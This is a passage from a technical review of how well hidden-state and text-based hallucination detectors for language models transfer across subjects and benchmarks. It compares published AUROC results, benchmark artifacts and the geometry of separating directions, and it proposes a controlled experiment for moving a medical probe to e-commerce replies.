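Llama-3.2-1B got about 58% of the BioASQ questions wrong, so guessing by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50. The hidden-state probe therefore lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on BioASQ. On TriviaQA, by the same calculation, it lost less than a quarter.

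Vathul and colleagues don't name the training data for the second numbers. They probably trained each probe on the two datasets it wasn't tested on, which would explain the difference. A probe tested on TriviaQA would have trained partly on Jeopardy, which has similar questions, while a probe tested on BioASQ would have trained only on general knowledge.

ShED-HD held up better, perhaps because uncertainty looks more alike across subjects than hidden states do. All these results come from one small model, though, and a low macro-F1 can reflect a misplaced threshold, poor ranking or both. The results also cover only transfer into medicine, and the company wants to transfer a probe from medicine to e-commerce. Cavus and colleagues found that their biomedical probe transferred worse to general questions than the general probes did to biomedical ones, so the company can't assume that the loss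 is the same in both directions.

### Smaller drops between similar question sets

Detectors lose less performance on a new dataset when all the datasets contain general questions with short factual answers. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested detectors on four such datasets, with 10,000 questions from each.

1. At each layer, take the change in a token's hidden state, Δx, and measure how far it points towards the hidden state of each token in the context. Normalise these values so that they add up to 1.
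2. Take the layer's attention weights, which show how much the model drew on each of those tokens.
3. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ. A large value suggests that the change came mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers and less from the context.
4. Average this value over the answer's tokens, which leaves one number per layer, and train a small neural network on those numbers.

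With Gemma-2-9B, moving to another dataset reduced the average AUROC by 8.61% for this probe, 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for semantic entropy probes. Zhang and colleagues write AUROC points as percentages elsewhere in the paper, so 8.61% probably means a drop of about 0.086. They also published full matrices for their own probe on two other models. The Llama-3-8B matrix follows.

| Trained on ↓ / tested on → | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
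|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.760** | 0.721 | 0.755 | 0.629 |
| SQuAD | 0.734 | **0.763** | 0.729 | 0.566 |
| HotpotQA | 0.778 | 0.735 | **0.798** | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.675 | **0.733** |

The transfer gap is 0.078, about 30% of the probe's advantage over chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, it is 0.062, or about 22%. Two of the scores on TriviaQA are below 0.6, although Zhang and colleagues describe all the values as above it.

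Overlap between the datasets accounts for some of the good results. HaluEval's question-answering part takes its questions from HotpotQA, so moving a probe between these two datasets changes its score little. On HaluEval, the probe trained on HotpotQA scores higher than the one trained on HaluEval itself (0.778 against 0.760). Without the two results for transfer between these datasets, the gap for Llama-3-8B rises from 0.078 to 0.094.

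All four sets also ask for a short fact, so the answers have similar lengths and the model makes similar mistakes, usually naming the wrong person, place or number. A sign of error in one set, such as a certain pattern of uncertainty at the name, is therefore likely to accompany errors in the others. The hidden states are more alike than those for a news summary and a business description would be, so the probe has to extrapolate less. SAPLMA lost only about 0.10 under these conditions.

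RAGTruth's question task resembles SQuAD in that both consist of questions about short passages, but the four detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on it scored between 0.489 and 0.509 on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B. Misplaced thresholds may explain some of these scores. Another likely reason is that the two datasets were labeled differently. RAGTruth's annotators marked any unsupported part of an answer, while the judge for SQuAD compared the answer with a reference. A correct answer with an added invented detail is therefore hallucinated under RAGTruth's labeling but may count as correct under SQuAD's.

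The company also faces that kind of change. Its medical labels might record whether the model chose the right exam option, while the shop would want to catch a reply that names the right jacket but invents a discount.

### Broad training on long answers

The most encouraging results come from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Its probes score every token in an answer for the risk that it belongs to an invented entity, such as a false name, date or citation. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

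To get training data, Obeso and colleagues had language models write long answers to thousands of prompts about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. They added some trivia answers and trained two versions of the probe. The linear version is a logistic regression. The other adds LoRA adapters, small trained additions to the language model's weights that make errors easier to detect. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

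| Test set | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers, as in training) | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.719 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.654 |
| TriviaQA (short answers, as in training) | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.910 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning, not in training) | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.852 |

The probes performed no worse on medical prompts, and the same was true with Llama-3.3-70B. But the training prompts already covered a wide range of topics, including how viruses copy their DNA, so this isn't a clean test of a change of subject. It is better evidence that a probe trained on many subjects can handle new prompts from a subject close to some of them.

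Noisy labels make the scores harder to interpret. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling method caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The method also counts an entity as hallucinated when the web search finds too little information. If the medical and training labels share these flaws, a probe could score well partly by recognising obscure names.

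Mathematics is further from the training data, but the scores there are still high. With the 8B model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe without any training on labels, while with the 70B model the linear probe was ahead, by 0.864 to 0.793. Mathematical solutions contain no entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score in each solution. A longer solution has more chances to contain a high score, so if wrong solutions tend to be longer, length alone would help the probe. The main results don't separate this effect from a general ability to detect wrong answers.

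A probe with adapters, trained on one language model's answers, worked almost as well on another model's answers, usually coming within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal AUROC. The probe's own model processes the other model's finished text, as in Rathmayr and colleagues' method, so the company could keep its medical model and run the shop assistant's answers through it.

The form of the answer mattered more. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more trivia to the training data didn't close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. A detector trained on short medical exam answers would have to make the shift from short to long, where the loss was larger, to work on a shop assistant's long replies.

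Even a probe that transferred perfectly would miss some errors in e-commerce text. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch false relations between real things, or statements that contradict a supplied source. If an assistant wrongly claims that a real charger fits a real laptop, both products exist, and the error may only be visible in the product record. The probes also miss many of the errors they are designed to catch. On long answers, the better version finds about 70% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for production use.

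### Business listings, manuals and shop assistants

There seems to be no published test of a detector trained on medical text and applied to e-commerce content, so the nearest evidence comes from business listings and product manuals.

RAGTruth's business descriptions contain the kind of error a shop would worry about. In one example, an Indian restaurant's listing gives its WiFi as "no", but Llama-2-7B's description lists free WiFi. As the first table showed, ReDeEP and SAPLMA did badly on this task, with AUROCs of 0.395 and 0.548.

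A detector that compares the answer with its source might seem better suited to listings. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) built one such detector, *Luna*, from an entailment model with 440 million parameters. Luna takes the question, the source documents and the answer as input, and estimates whether the documents support each token of the answer. The answer's hallucination score is one minus the support score of its least supported token.

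Luna was trained only on question answering, and it performed poorly on the business descriptions in RAGTruth. It caught 91.2% of the descriptions that contained hallucinations, but only 64.9% of those it flagged actually contained any. About two-thirds of the descriptions written by RAGTruth's six models contain hallucinations, so flagging at random would give about the same precision. The threshold was a compromise across all three tasks, and a different one might have worked better for the descriptions.

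The result was much better on product manuals. Belyi and colleagues collected document-based questions from five fields, had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku answer them, and used GPT-4-turbo to label the answers. They then compared a version of Luna trained on all five fields with one trained only on biomedical and general-knowledge data.

| Field | Trained on all five fields | Trained on biomedical and general data |
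|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Legal | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Customer support is the closest domain to e-commerce in these experiments. Its questions come from three datasets. *RAGBench* (2024) describes two of them, one covering manuals for consumer electronics and the other covering the manual for a Jeep. Shoppers might ask similar questions about what a device can do.

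The drop of 0.02 is a good sign for detectors that check answers against a document, but it is little evidence about the company's probe, which doesn't receive a document as a separate input. Each AUROC also has a margin of error of about 0.05, because the test set had only 600 answers, of which 22% were hallucinated. General-knowledge data may have helped the transfer as much as biomedical data did. GPT-4-turbo labelled the data in every field, so the scores measure agreement with its judgments, which people might not share. Galileo, the company that developed Luna, produced the study.

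In finance, where many questions require calculations from tables, the version without finance data lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since the other version had trained on 38,000 finance examples and 4,000 from customer support. But shops also keep much of their information in tables. Luna's results suggest that a detector from another field could do well on a question about how to pair headphones and badly on one about which of four headphones is cheapest per hour of battery life.

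*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes a detector trained directly on service conversations to judge whether a reply is hallucinated. People check the replies it flags, and its false alarms go back into the training data as difficult examples of correct replies. This could help the detector accept replies such as "I don't know", which a medical detector might wrongly flag, but the paper doesn't show how a detector from another domain would do on the same conversations.

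The materials for that test already exist. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's simulated store could label many shop replies without human annotators, although people would need to check some of its labels for product attributes. Anyone with a medical probe could run those replies through the language model the probe was trained on and compute the missing AUROC.

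## Checking that the subject, and not the benchmark, causes the drop

Suppose the medical probe got an AUROC of 0.55 on shop replies in that test. The company would know that it couldn't use the probe as it stands, but not whether the change of subject caused the low score. Datasets on different subjects usually differ in other ways too, as Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains did, and any of these differences can make a detector fail.

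The cause of the drop determines which labels are worth paying for. If the probe fails because it was trained only on exam options, the company could label answers that its medical assistant has already given. Those labels won't help much if the probe fails because shopping is a different subject.

### Failed transfer without a change of subject

Marín's study of sentence-embedding detectors is a good example because someone who reads its first version quickly could conclude that detectors fail whenever the subject changes. Marín published that version in January 2026 and a heavily revised one in May. The detector uses an encoder φ to assess an answer r to a question q in four steps.

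1. Encode the question and the answer, and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Take the displacement from the question to the answer and scale it to length 1 as well: δ(q, r) = (φ(r) − φ(q)) / ‖φ(r) − φ(q)‖.
3. Average these displacements over a set of verified question-answer pairs and scale the result to length 1. This is the reference direction, μ.
4. Score a new answer as Γ = δ(q, r) · μ, the cosine of the angle between its displacement and the reference direction. A low value is a sign of hallucination.

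Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation, though real encoders use hundreds. If μ is (0.6, 0.8), an answer with displacement (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one with displacement (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The January version applied this detector to three benchmarks: the question-answering and dialogue parts of HaluEval, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite a common misconception. The AUROC averaged 0.81 when the reference pairs came from the benchmark under test and 0.50 when they came from another benchmark, with 0.38 for the worst combination. The three reference directions were almost at right angles, with cosines of −0.15, −0.11 and 0.06. The direction from a question to a typical correct answer in one benchmark therefore has little in common with the reference direction from another.

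None of these benchmarks is about a particular subject, though. Both parts of HaluEval draw on general knowledge, one in single answers and the other in conversation. The benchmarks also get their wrong answers in different ways. ChatGPT was instructed to write HaluEval's, while TruthfulQA's repeat popular myths. Marín attributes the failed transfer mainly to traces that such methods leave in the text, but accepts that real differences between domains may contribute.

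The May version contains an example of such a trace. It tests a simple score, the cosine similarity between the question and the answer. On HaluEval's questions, the score gets an AUROC of 0.941 because correct answers are closer to the question than hallucinated ones. On TruthfulQA, the false answers are closer, and the AUROC falls to 0.365. An entailment model's AUROC also falls, from 0.748 to 0.311. Marín attributes much of this to style, since TruthfulQA's truthful answers tend to be long and hedged and its false ones short and confident.

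A detector that had learned only to label answers far from the question as hallucinated would therefore score very well on one benchmark and below chance on the other. Some of the below-chance scores in Vaddi and Vaddi's matrix could have a similar cause.

### Changing the subject and keeping the writer

Marín's January version also included a test that comes closer to isolating the subject. It used 142 false answers written by hand, 50 in finance, 50 in medicine and 42 in law. These were confabulations, which invent something foreign to the question, such as a nonexistent institution or mechanism. A single reference direction for all three fields got an AUROC of 0.96, with 1.000 in finance, 0.913 in medicine and 0.935 in law. Moving between fields lowered performance by only 3.8%.

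That loss is small compared with the fall from 0.81 to 0.50 between benchmarks, but the samples are too small to measure it properly, as Marín acknowledges. If the 50 medical confabulations were tested against 50 correct answers, the AUROC of 0.913 would have a margin of error of about 0.06, which is larger than the loss.

The test may also overstate how well the detector transfers. A flaw that differs between two datasets makes transfer look worse than it is, but a shared flaw has the opposite effect. If people wrote all the false answers and the correct ones came from reference material, the detector could learn to distinguish these two kinds of prose, which would work in any field. The perfect score in finance is at least as consistent with this explanation as with a universal sign of confabulation.

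The May version leaves out the transfer matrix. It still claims that one direction can work across subjects when the errors are clear departures from the topic, but it gives no comparable test of this. It relies instead on 212 question-answer pairs from nine fields, which Marín built by a more careful method. Someone with no expertise answered each question from memory, and the correct answer came from authoritative sources. Marín kept the two answers within 20% of each other in length, and they average 57.3 and 55.6 words.

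Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote plausible false answers to the same 212 questions. For each set, Marín counted how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance.

| False answers | How they were written | Correct answer closer, across four encoders |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, sample of 500 | by ChatGPT, on instruction | 88% to 97% |
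| 212 questions in nine fields | by Claude, on instruction | 73% to 76% |
| The same 212 questions | by a person, from memory | 69% to 78% |

Marín concludes that scores on HaluEval mostly reflect traces left by telling a model to write something false. The middle row doesn't fit that conclusion well, because Claude was also told to write something false and its answers were about as hard to detect as the human ones. The distance between the correct and false answers seems to be a better explanation. The average cosine similarity between them is only 0.10 to 0.45 on HaluEval with three of the encoders (0.78 with the fourth), but 0.86 to 0.96 for Claude's answers. HaluEval's method of generating false answers makes them easy to detect, and another method might not.

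The nine fields also allow subjects to be compared while the writer, method and answer length stay the same. Detection was 56.9% in fields where answers follow a fixed template, and 87.8% in what Marín calls declarative fields, where people explain how something works. The writer, asked about a database command that groups rows, might instead describe a way of splitting work between machines, which changes only one slot of the template. The same person, asked how gene editing works, might instead describe protein folding, which brings in a different vocabulary.

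These percentages match 37 of the 65 programming questions and 129 of the other 147. The total, 166 of 212 or 78.3%, equals the overall rate for one of the four encoders. So the "template" group is probably just programming, and the other group includes finance and law, even though Marín argues elsewhere that errors about financial rules also keep the vocabulary of a correct answer.

This is a difference in difficulty rather than a failure of transfer, because cosine similarity to the question isn't trained on any domain. It suggests that some subjects would score low even on the diagonal of a transfer matrix, where the training and test subjects are the same. But one person wrote all 212 false answers, and someone who knows a little programming may write unusually convincing false answers about code. Four of the nine fields also have fewer than 15 questions each, so their individual scores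 are weak evidence.

### How much the wording gives away

Checking whether text alone can separate the two classes can catch such problems before they affect a transfer matrix. *PARALLAX* does this for 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B. Its text-only control has no access to the language model and computes the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. TF-IDF represents a text by its words, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection.

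The study also introduces a probe, DRIFT, which averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at four layers between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. For every pair of layers, it computes the difference between the two averaged states, the length of that difference, and the cosine between the states. It then fits a logistic regression to the resulting 49,164 numbers, with only about 400 training examples for most of the datasets.

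In the table, "supplied" means that the benchmark provided the answers and the model only read them.

| Dataset | Subject | Answers | Text-only control | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | general knowledge | supplied | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | medicine | supplied | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Legal | court cases | supplied | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | supplied | 0.69 | 0.73 |
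| HaluBench | several | generated | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | news and question answering | generated | none | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, DRIFT does no better than a comparison of words, so its score of 0.96 is no evidence that it has found anything inside the model. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62. Part of that drop may be because a model's own mistakes are harder to recognise than ChatGPT's deliberate ones.

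The control uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector never has, so a high score for the control doesn't prove that a detector could use the same shortcut from the answer alone. Marín's results provide that evidence for HaluEval, where cosine similarity to the question reaches 0.941 without a reference.

The medical and legal datasets are harder to interpret. Their wording separates the classes fairly well, yet DRIFT is close to chance on both, so a shortcut can exist without a given probe using it. Another detector in the comparison, which uses the change in the hidden state from just before the answer to just after it, scored 1.00 on MedHallu and 0.97 on the legal cases. *PARALLAX* dismisses both scores as artifacts of how the answers were supplied. A company whose medical probe had a near-perfect score on this kind of data has reason to distrust that score and to expect a lower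 one even on its own medical assistant's answers.

One detector, which uses only the probabilities the model assigns to each token, passed the study's check on MedHallu, scoring 0.87 against the control's 0.71. But GPT-4 generated MedHallu's answer pairs, and a model's token probabilities may reflect how an answer was written as well as whether it is true. The same detector scored 0.52 on RAGTruth.

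*PARALLAX* also includes a six-by-six transfer matrix for DRIFT, with rows for medicine and law. The study concludes that probes transfer between datasets of the same kind (both with supplied answers, or both with generated ones) but collapse between the two kinds. The numbers don't support this, since the 14 transfers within a kind average 0.503 and the 16 between kinds average 0.505. The study's own example of a successful transfer, 0.725 from HaluEval to HaluBench, goes from supplied answers to generated ones.

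We can't use the medical row to measure how much performance drops outside medicine either, because the MedHallu probe already did poorly on MedHallu itself. It scored 0.401 there, compared with 0.531 on the legal cases and 0.327 on HaluBench. The study also reports an AUROC for the same probe on MedHallu of 0.55 in the main results and 0.890 in an appendix, and doesn't explain why the three values differ.

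HaluBench gives the best evidence that DRIFT responds to more than wording, because the probe beats the control there by 0.14, but even this evidence is less secure than it looks. A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows the control scoring about 0.50 on generated answers, while the main results give it 0.77 on HaluBench. Marín lists HaluBench among the benchmarks in which a language model wrote the wrong answers, which could explain why the control scores so well there from wording alone.

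### Answers a model reads and answers it writes

Datasets of supplied answers are popular because they are easy to label and give equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, chose them to study hidden states without the complications of free generation. They also ran a small pilot to test whether their results held for text the model had written itself.

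The pilot used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and TruthfulQA throughout. On supplied answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.943. Lee and colleagues then computed the mean-shift direction for the supplied answers. This is the vector from the average hidden state of the correct answers to that of the hallucinated ones. They used it to score 817 of the model's own answers (447 correct and 370 hallucinated). The AUROC was 0.477, which is within the range of 0.46 to 0.54 where random scores would land in 95% of samples of this size. The mean-shift direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the one for supplied answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

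The fall from 0.943 to 0.477 probably compares two different detectors. The first score appears to come from a logistic regression on the whole hidden state, and the second comes from the mean-shift direction alone. That direction scored 0.815 on supplied TruthfulQA answers with the base version of the same model. A fairer estimate of the fall is therefore from about 0.82 to 0.48, which still removes the whole advantage over chance.

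Here the benchmark and the model stayed the same, so a change of subject can't explain the failure. But the labels must have changed along with the text. The benchmark includes labels for the supplied answers, but the model's own answers had to be judged separately, and the description of the pilot omits how this was done. It also includes no score for a probe trained on the model's own answers. Without that score, it's unclear whether the direction changed or whether this model's own errors leave little trace in its hidden states.

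The direction may move because a model reading someone else's answer can encounter words it would never have chosen, and its hidden state may encode how unlikely they were. *PARALLAX* similarly argues that hidden states for supplied text partly encode how well the text matches the model's training data. When the model writes its own answer, it chooses words to which it gives a high probability, so much of that signal disappears.

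*HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations that occur even though the model knows the right answer, reports evidence in the same direction, but only in a footnote. Probes trained on a general-purpose dataset were worse at detecting a model's own hallucinations than probes trained on data collected from that model. The study's main transfer test was more reassuring. Probes trained under some prompts still detected hallucinations under others, even though different prompts made Llama-3.1-8B hallucinate on different trivia questions.

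A change of author doesn't always matter, either. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on another model's answers. In that experiment, all the answers were long replies that models had written without being asked to include errors, and one procedure labelled them all. Performance seems to drop when a probe trained on errors that someone wrote for a benchmark is used on errors that a model makes without being asked to. A probe trained on medical exam options would face that change whether the company used it in a shop or in its own medical assistant.

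### An experiment that varies only the subject

To measure how much of the drop the change in subject causes, the company needs two new datasets that differ, as far as possible, only in subject.

1. Use one language model for everything, with the same settings. It should write all the answers, and the probe should read the same layer and the same tokens in both subjects.
2. Give every question the same prompt layout: a short record, then a question about it. In medicine the record could be a drug leaflet, and in the shop a product listing. This also removes the difference between answering from memory and answering from a document.
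3. Match the kinds of question. "What is the maximum daily dose?" corresponds to "How long does the battery last?", and "Can I take this with ibuprofen?" to "Does this charger fit my laptop?" Both sets should include questions that the record doesn't answer.
4. Ask for answers in the same form, such as one or two sentences, and let the model make its own mistakes. Nobody should write wrong answers or instruct a model to write them.
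5. Apply one labelling rule, for example that an answer is hallucinated if the record doesn't support every claim in it. The same people should label both sets and treat "the listing doesn't say" the same way in each.
6. Match the lengths of the answers between subjects, and of correct and hallucinated answers within each. Marín's limit of 20% is a reasonable target. Where matching isn't practical, a detector that uses only length will show how much is at stake. On the three datasets in Lee and colleagues' main experiments, length alone got AUROCs of 0.546, 0.610 and 0.511.
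7. Train each probe on the same number of answers with the same share of hallucinations. Otherwise a weaker probe may just be one that had less to learn from.

The labelling rule needs particular care because it can reverse a comparison between detectors. Marín's directional score beat an entailment model by 0.243 in AUROC on expert-annotated claims from 32 specialist fields, but lost by 0.131 on biographies written by GPT-3. Marín attributes the reversal to the biography dataset's labelling rule, which counts any incorrect detail as a major error and so mixes inventions with small substitutions that the directional score can't detect.

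Each cell of the resulting transfer matrix should also contain the score of a text-only baseline, such as a logistic regression on TF-IDF vectors of the question and answer, trained and tested on the same examples as the probe. Unlike the control in *PARALLAX*, this baseline needs no reference answer. If it matches the probe within a subject, the hidden states add nothing, and the company could use the cheaper detector. If it also does well across subjects, the two datasets share some feature of wording, and the probe's transfer score may be too high, as Marín's may have been in January. If the baseline scores well, the company should check whether real customers' questions produce the same pattern. A good text score isn't always a flaw, since a model may really hedge more when it is wrong.

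The last control is a split within one dataset. The company could train a probe on heart drugs and test it on skin treatments, with everything else unchanged. The drop in performance would show the effect of a small change of topic, and a random split of the same data would show how much of that drop is noise. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they divided TruthfulQA by question category. The mean-shift directions of the two halves had an average cosine of 0.849, compared with 0.116 between different datasets. Mishra and colleagues' medical probe lost far less performance on unfamiliar specialties than on another exam. Both results suggest that a change of topic within a dataset has a limited effect, but heart drugs and skin treatments are much closer to each other than either is to headphones.

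The company can use these datasets to split the drop by cause. The three scores below are invented, and all are for the same held-out shop replies.

| Probe | AUROC on shop replies |
|---|---|
| Trained on matched shop replies | 0.80 |
| Trained on matched medical answers | 0.72 |
| The existing probe, trained on medical exam options | 0.55 |

In this example, the change of subject lowers the score by 0.08. The other 0.17 of the drop comes from everything else that separates exam options from the assistant's own answers. The company could recover the 0.17 by labelling medical answers in the new format, and it would need shop labels only for the test. If the middle score were 0.57 instead, more medical labels would be almost useless.

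The test set has to be large enough to tell these cases apart. With 250 hallucinated and 250 correct replies, each score has a margin of error of about 0.04, which is easily small enough to detect a difference of 0.17 and just small enough to detect one of 0.08. If one shop reply in ten is hallucinated, someone has to label about 2,500 replies to find 250 hallucinated ones.

Matching can't remove every difference between the two subjects. The model's training data probably contains more about common drugs than about a charger that came out last month, and the model may make different mistakes about each. These differences are part of the change of subject, so the experiment should leave them in. Matching also makes the shop replies less realistic, so the company would still have to test its chosen probe on ordinary conversations before relying on it.

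## Why the separating direction differs between domains

A medical probe can't rank e-commerce answers if the direction that separates hallucinated from correct answers in medicine doesn't separate them there. Several groups have measured these directions in different datasets and found that many are almost at right angles to one another. The groups disagree about the cause and about whether there is also one direction that works everywhere.

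### How much of the signal lies in one direction

The simplest candidate for the separating direction is the mean-shift direction, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated and correct answers. Lee and colleagues tested how well this direction detects hallucinations by itself, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets of supplied answers. The datasets were TruthfulQA and two sets of conversations, FaithDial and the dialogue part of HaluEval. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

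| Information the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| The mean-shift direction and four others | 0.891 |
| The whole hidden state, with regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean-shift direction | 0.499 |

The fall to 0.499 follows almost entirely from the definition of δ. Once δ is removed, correct and hallucinated answers have the same average along every remaining direction, so a linear classifier has no difference in averages to use. The score of 0.834 is more informative because it could easily have been much lower. One direction, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states, gives about three-quarters of the full probe's advantage over chance.

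The full probe does better because it can cancel noise. Suppose one component of the hidden state rises with both hallucination and answer length, and another rises with length alone. If both classes have the same average length, the second component doesn't contribute to δ, but a trained probe can still subtract it from the first to remove the effect of length. Lee and colleagues checked this with a method that computes Σ⁻¹δ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the hidden states spread in each direction and which components vary together. This method scored 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

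The mean-shift directions of different datasets are only weakly related. Their average cosine is about 0.12, compared with about 0.013 for random directions in a space of this size. Sampling noise can't be the main reason the value is low, since the two halves of TruthfulQA gave similar directions. Lee and colleagues publish absolute values, so some of the cosines may be slightly negative.

They also report a correlation of 0.86 between the cosine and the transfer AUROC. This is weak evidence because it comes from six transfers between three datasets. The cosine is the same from A to B as from B to A, so the six points have only three different cosines.

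### What a rotation does to the ranking

A simplified calculation shows how a turn in the separating direction lowers the AUROC. It is an illustration, not a measurement.

1. Assume that the correct answers and the hallucinated answers each form a round cloud of hidden states, with a normal distribution and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The centres of the two clouds are a distance dσ apart.
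2. Score each answer along a weight vector of length 1, at an angle θ to the line between the centres. The average scores of the two classes differ by dσ cos θ, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of σ.
3. Draw one hallucinated and one correct answer at random, and subtract the correct answer's score from the other. The difference has a normal distribution with mean dσ cos θ and standard deviation σ√2.
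4. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

With d = 1.4, a perfectly aligned probe gets 0.84, close to the 0.834 that Lee and colleagues measured.

| Angle | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.84 |
| 32° | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 83° | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |
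| 99° | −0.15 | 0.44 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.16 |

A probe still works almost as well when its direction is 30° (a cosine of 0.87) from the new domain's separating direction. At a cosine of 0.12, which is typical between Lee and colleagues' datasets, it is almost useless. At −0.15, the lowest cosine Marín found between benchmarks with sentence embeddings, it ranks answers slightly worse than chance.

By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.210, among the worst results in Vaddi and Vaddi, would require a cosine of about −0.8. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that close to opposite, which supports the idea that the probe tracks a feature whose link with errors reverses between domains.

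### Why a plain cosine can mislead

Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. In Llama-3.3-70B, Ying and colleagues found that the variance of their data was concentrated in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. If both classes have the same covariance Σ, but their spread differs by direction, the formula becomes AUROC = Φ(w · δ / √(2 wᵀΣw)), where w is the probe's weight vector and δ and Σ are those of the target domain. The term wᵀΣw is the variance of the probe's scores within each class.

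A probe with a low cosine can therefore still work if its scores vary little for reasons other than hallucination. With the same cosine of 0.12, if scores spread only a fifth as widely along the probe as along δ, the AUROC is Φ(1.4 × 0.12 × 5 / √2), or about 0.72 instead of 0.55.

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements that are true or false by definition got an AUROC of 0.99 on statements about the world, although the cosine similarity between the two domains' probes was near zero. The cosine similarity was also near zero between the probes for sycophantic lies and for definitions, but transfer between those domains reached an AUROC of only 0.60.

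To tell such cases apart, Ying and colleagues weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test answers. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. This close fit is expected because, if w_B is the best linear probe for the target and Σ is the spread within each class, the rotation formula still holds with the weighted cosine in place of cos θ and the separation that w_B achieves in place of d.

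Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on labeled shop answers, so the company can't use it to predict transfer without labels. If the company has enough labels to train that probe, it can measure the medical probe's AUROC directly. But the result shows that the cosine of 0.12 between mean-shift directions doesn't by itself prove that a probe will fail.

The other differences from the illustration seem less important. Lee and colleagues found that the scores along δ aren't normally distributed, though they are only moderately skewed. All the hidden states in a new domain may also shift together, which adds the same offset to every score. This affects the threshold but not the ranking.

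### Probes for seven tasks

Lee and colleagues used supplied answers, and in their pilot the mean-shift direction from such answers failed on a model's own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied answers that the models wrote themselves. They used three models and seven datasets: three of general-knowledge questions, one of questions about Wikipedia passages, two of arithmetic problems, and BioASQ for biomedicine. A language model compared each answer with a reference, so a hallucination here means a wrong answer. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, with probes on the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the answer.

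Probes for two of the general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well to each other. Most other pairs had cosines below 0.5, and the biomedical and arithmetic probes transferred poorly. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60° and leaves an AUROC of 0.69 in the illustration, so Azizian and colleagues overstate the separation when they describe anything below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was only 0.59, which Ying and colleagues attribute to plain cosine being a weak measure.

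#### Sparse probes

Azizian and colleagues then trained probes with an L1 penalty, as Vaddi and Vaddi did, to see which components of the hidden state each task needs. The sparse probes performed as well as the ordinary ones. Probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their components, while most pairs shared less than 15%.

Overlap can be this low even when the task stays the same. Lee and colleagues ranked components by a similar method on five overlapping samples of the same data, and only four of the top 20 appeared in all five rankings. Even 100 components chosen at random gave an AUROC of 0.840. As with the neuron probes, a small overlap doesn't show that two probes detect different things.

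#### Training on several tasks

If a common direction existed, training on several tasks might reveal it. For each of seven tasks, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on the other six, and it always performed substantially worse than a probe trained on the target task. A more flexible model, a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a layer that selects which to use for each answer, did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when its settings were tuned on the target task. The failure therefore isn't due to the simplicity of linear probes.

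Another test used labels from the target task to find the best weighted sum of the probes for the other six tasks. This sum still performed worse than a probe trained freely on the target, so the target's best direction isn't a combination of those six. The tasks could still share a common direction, because each of the six probes may also contain a large component specific to its own task, and six weights may not be enough to cancel these components.

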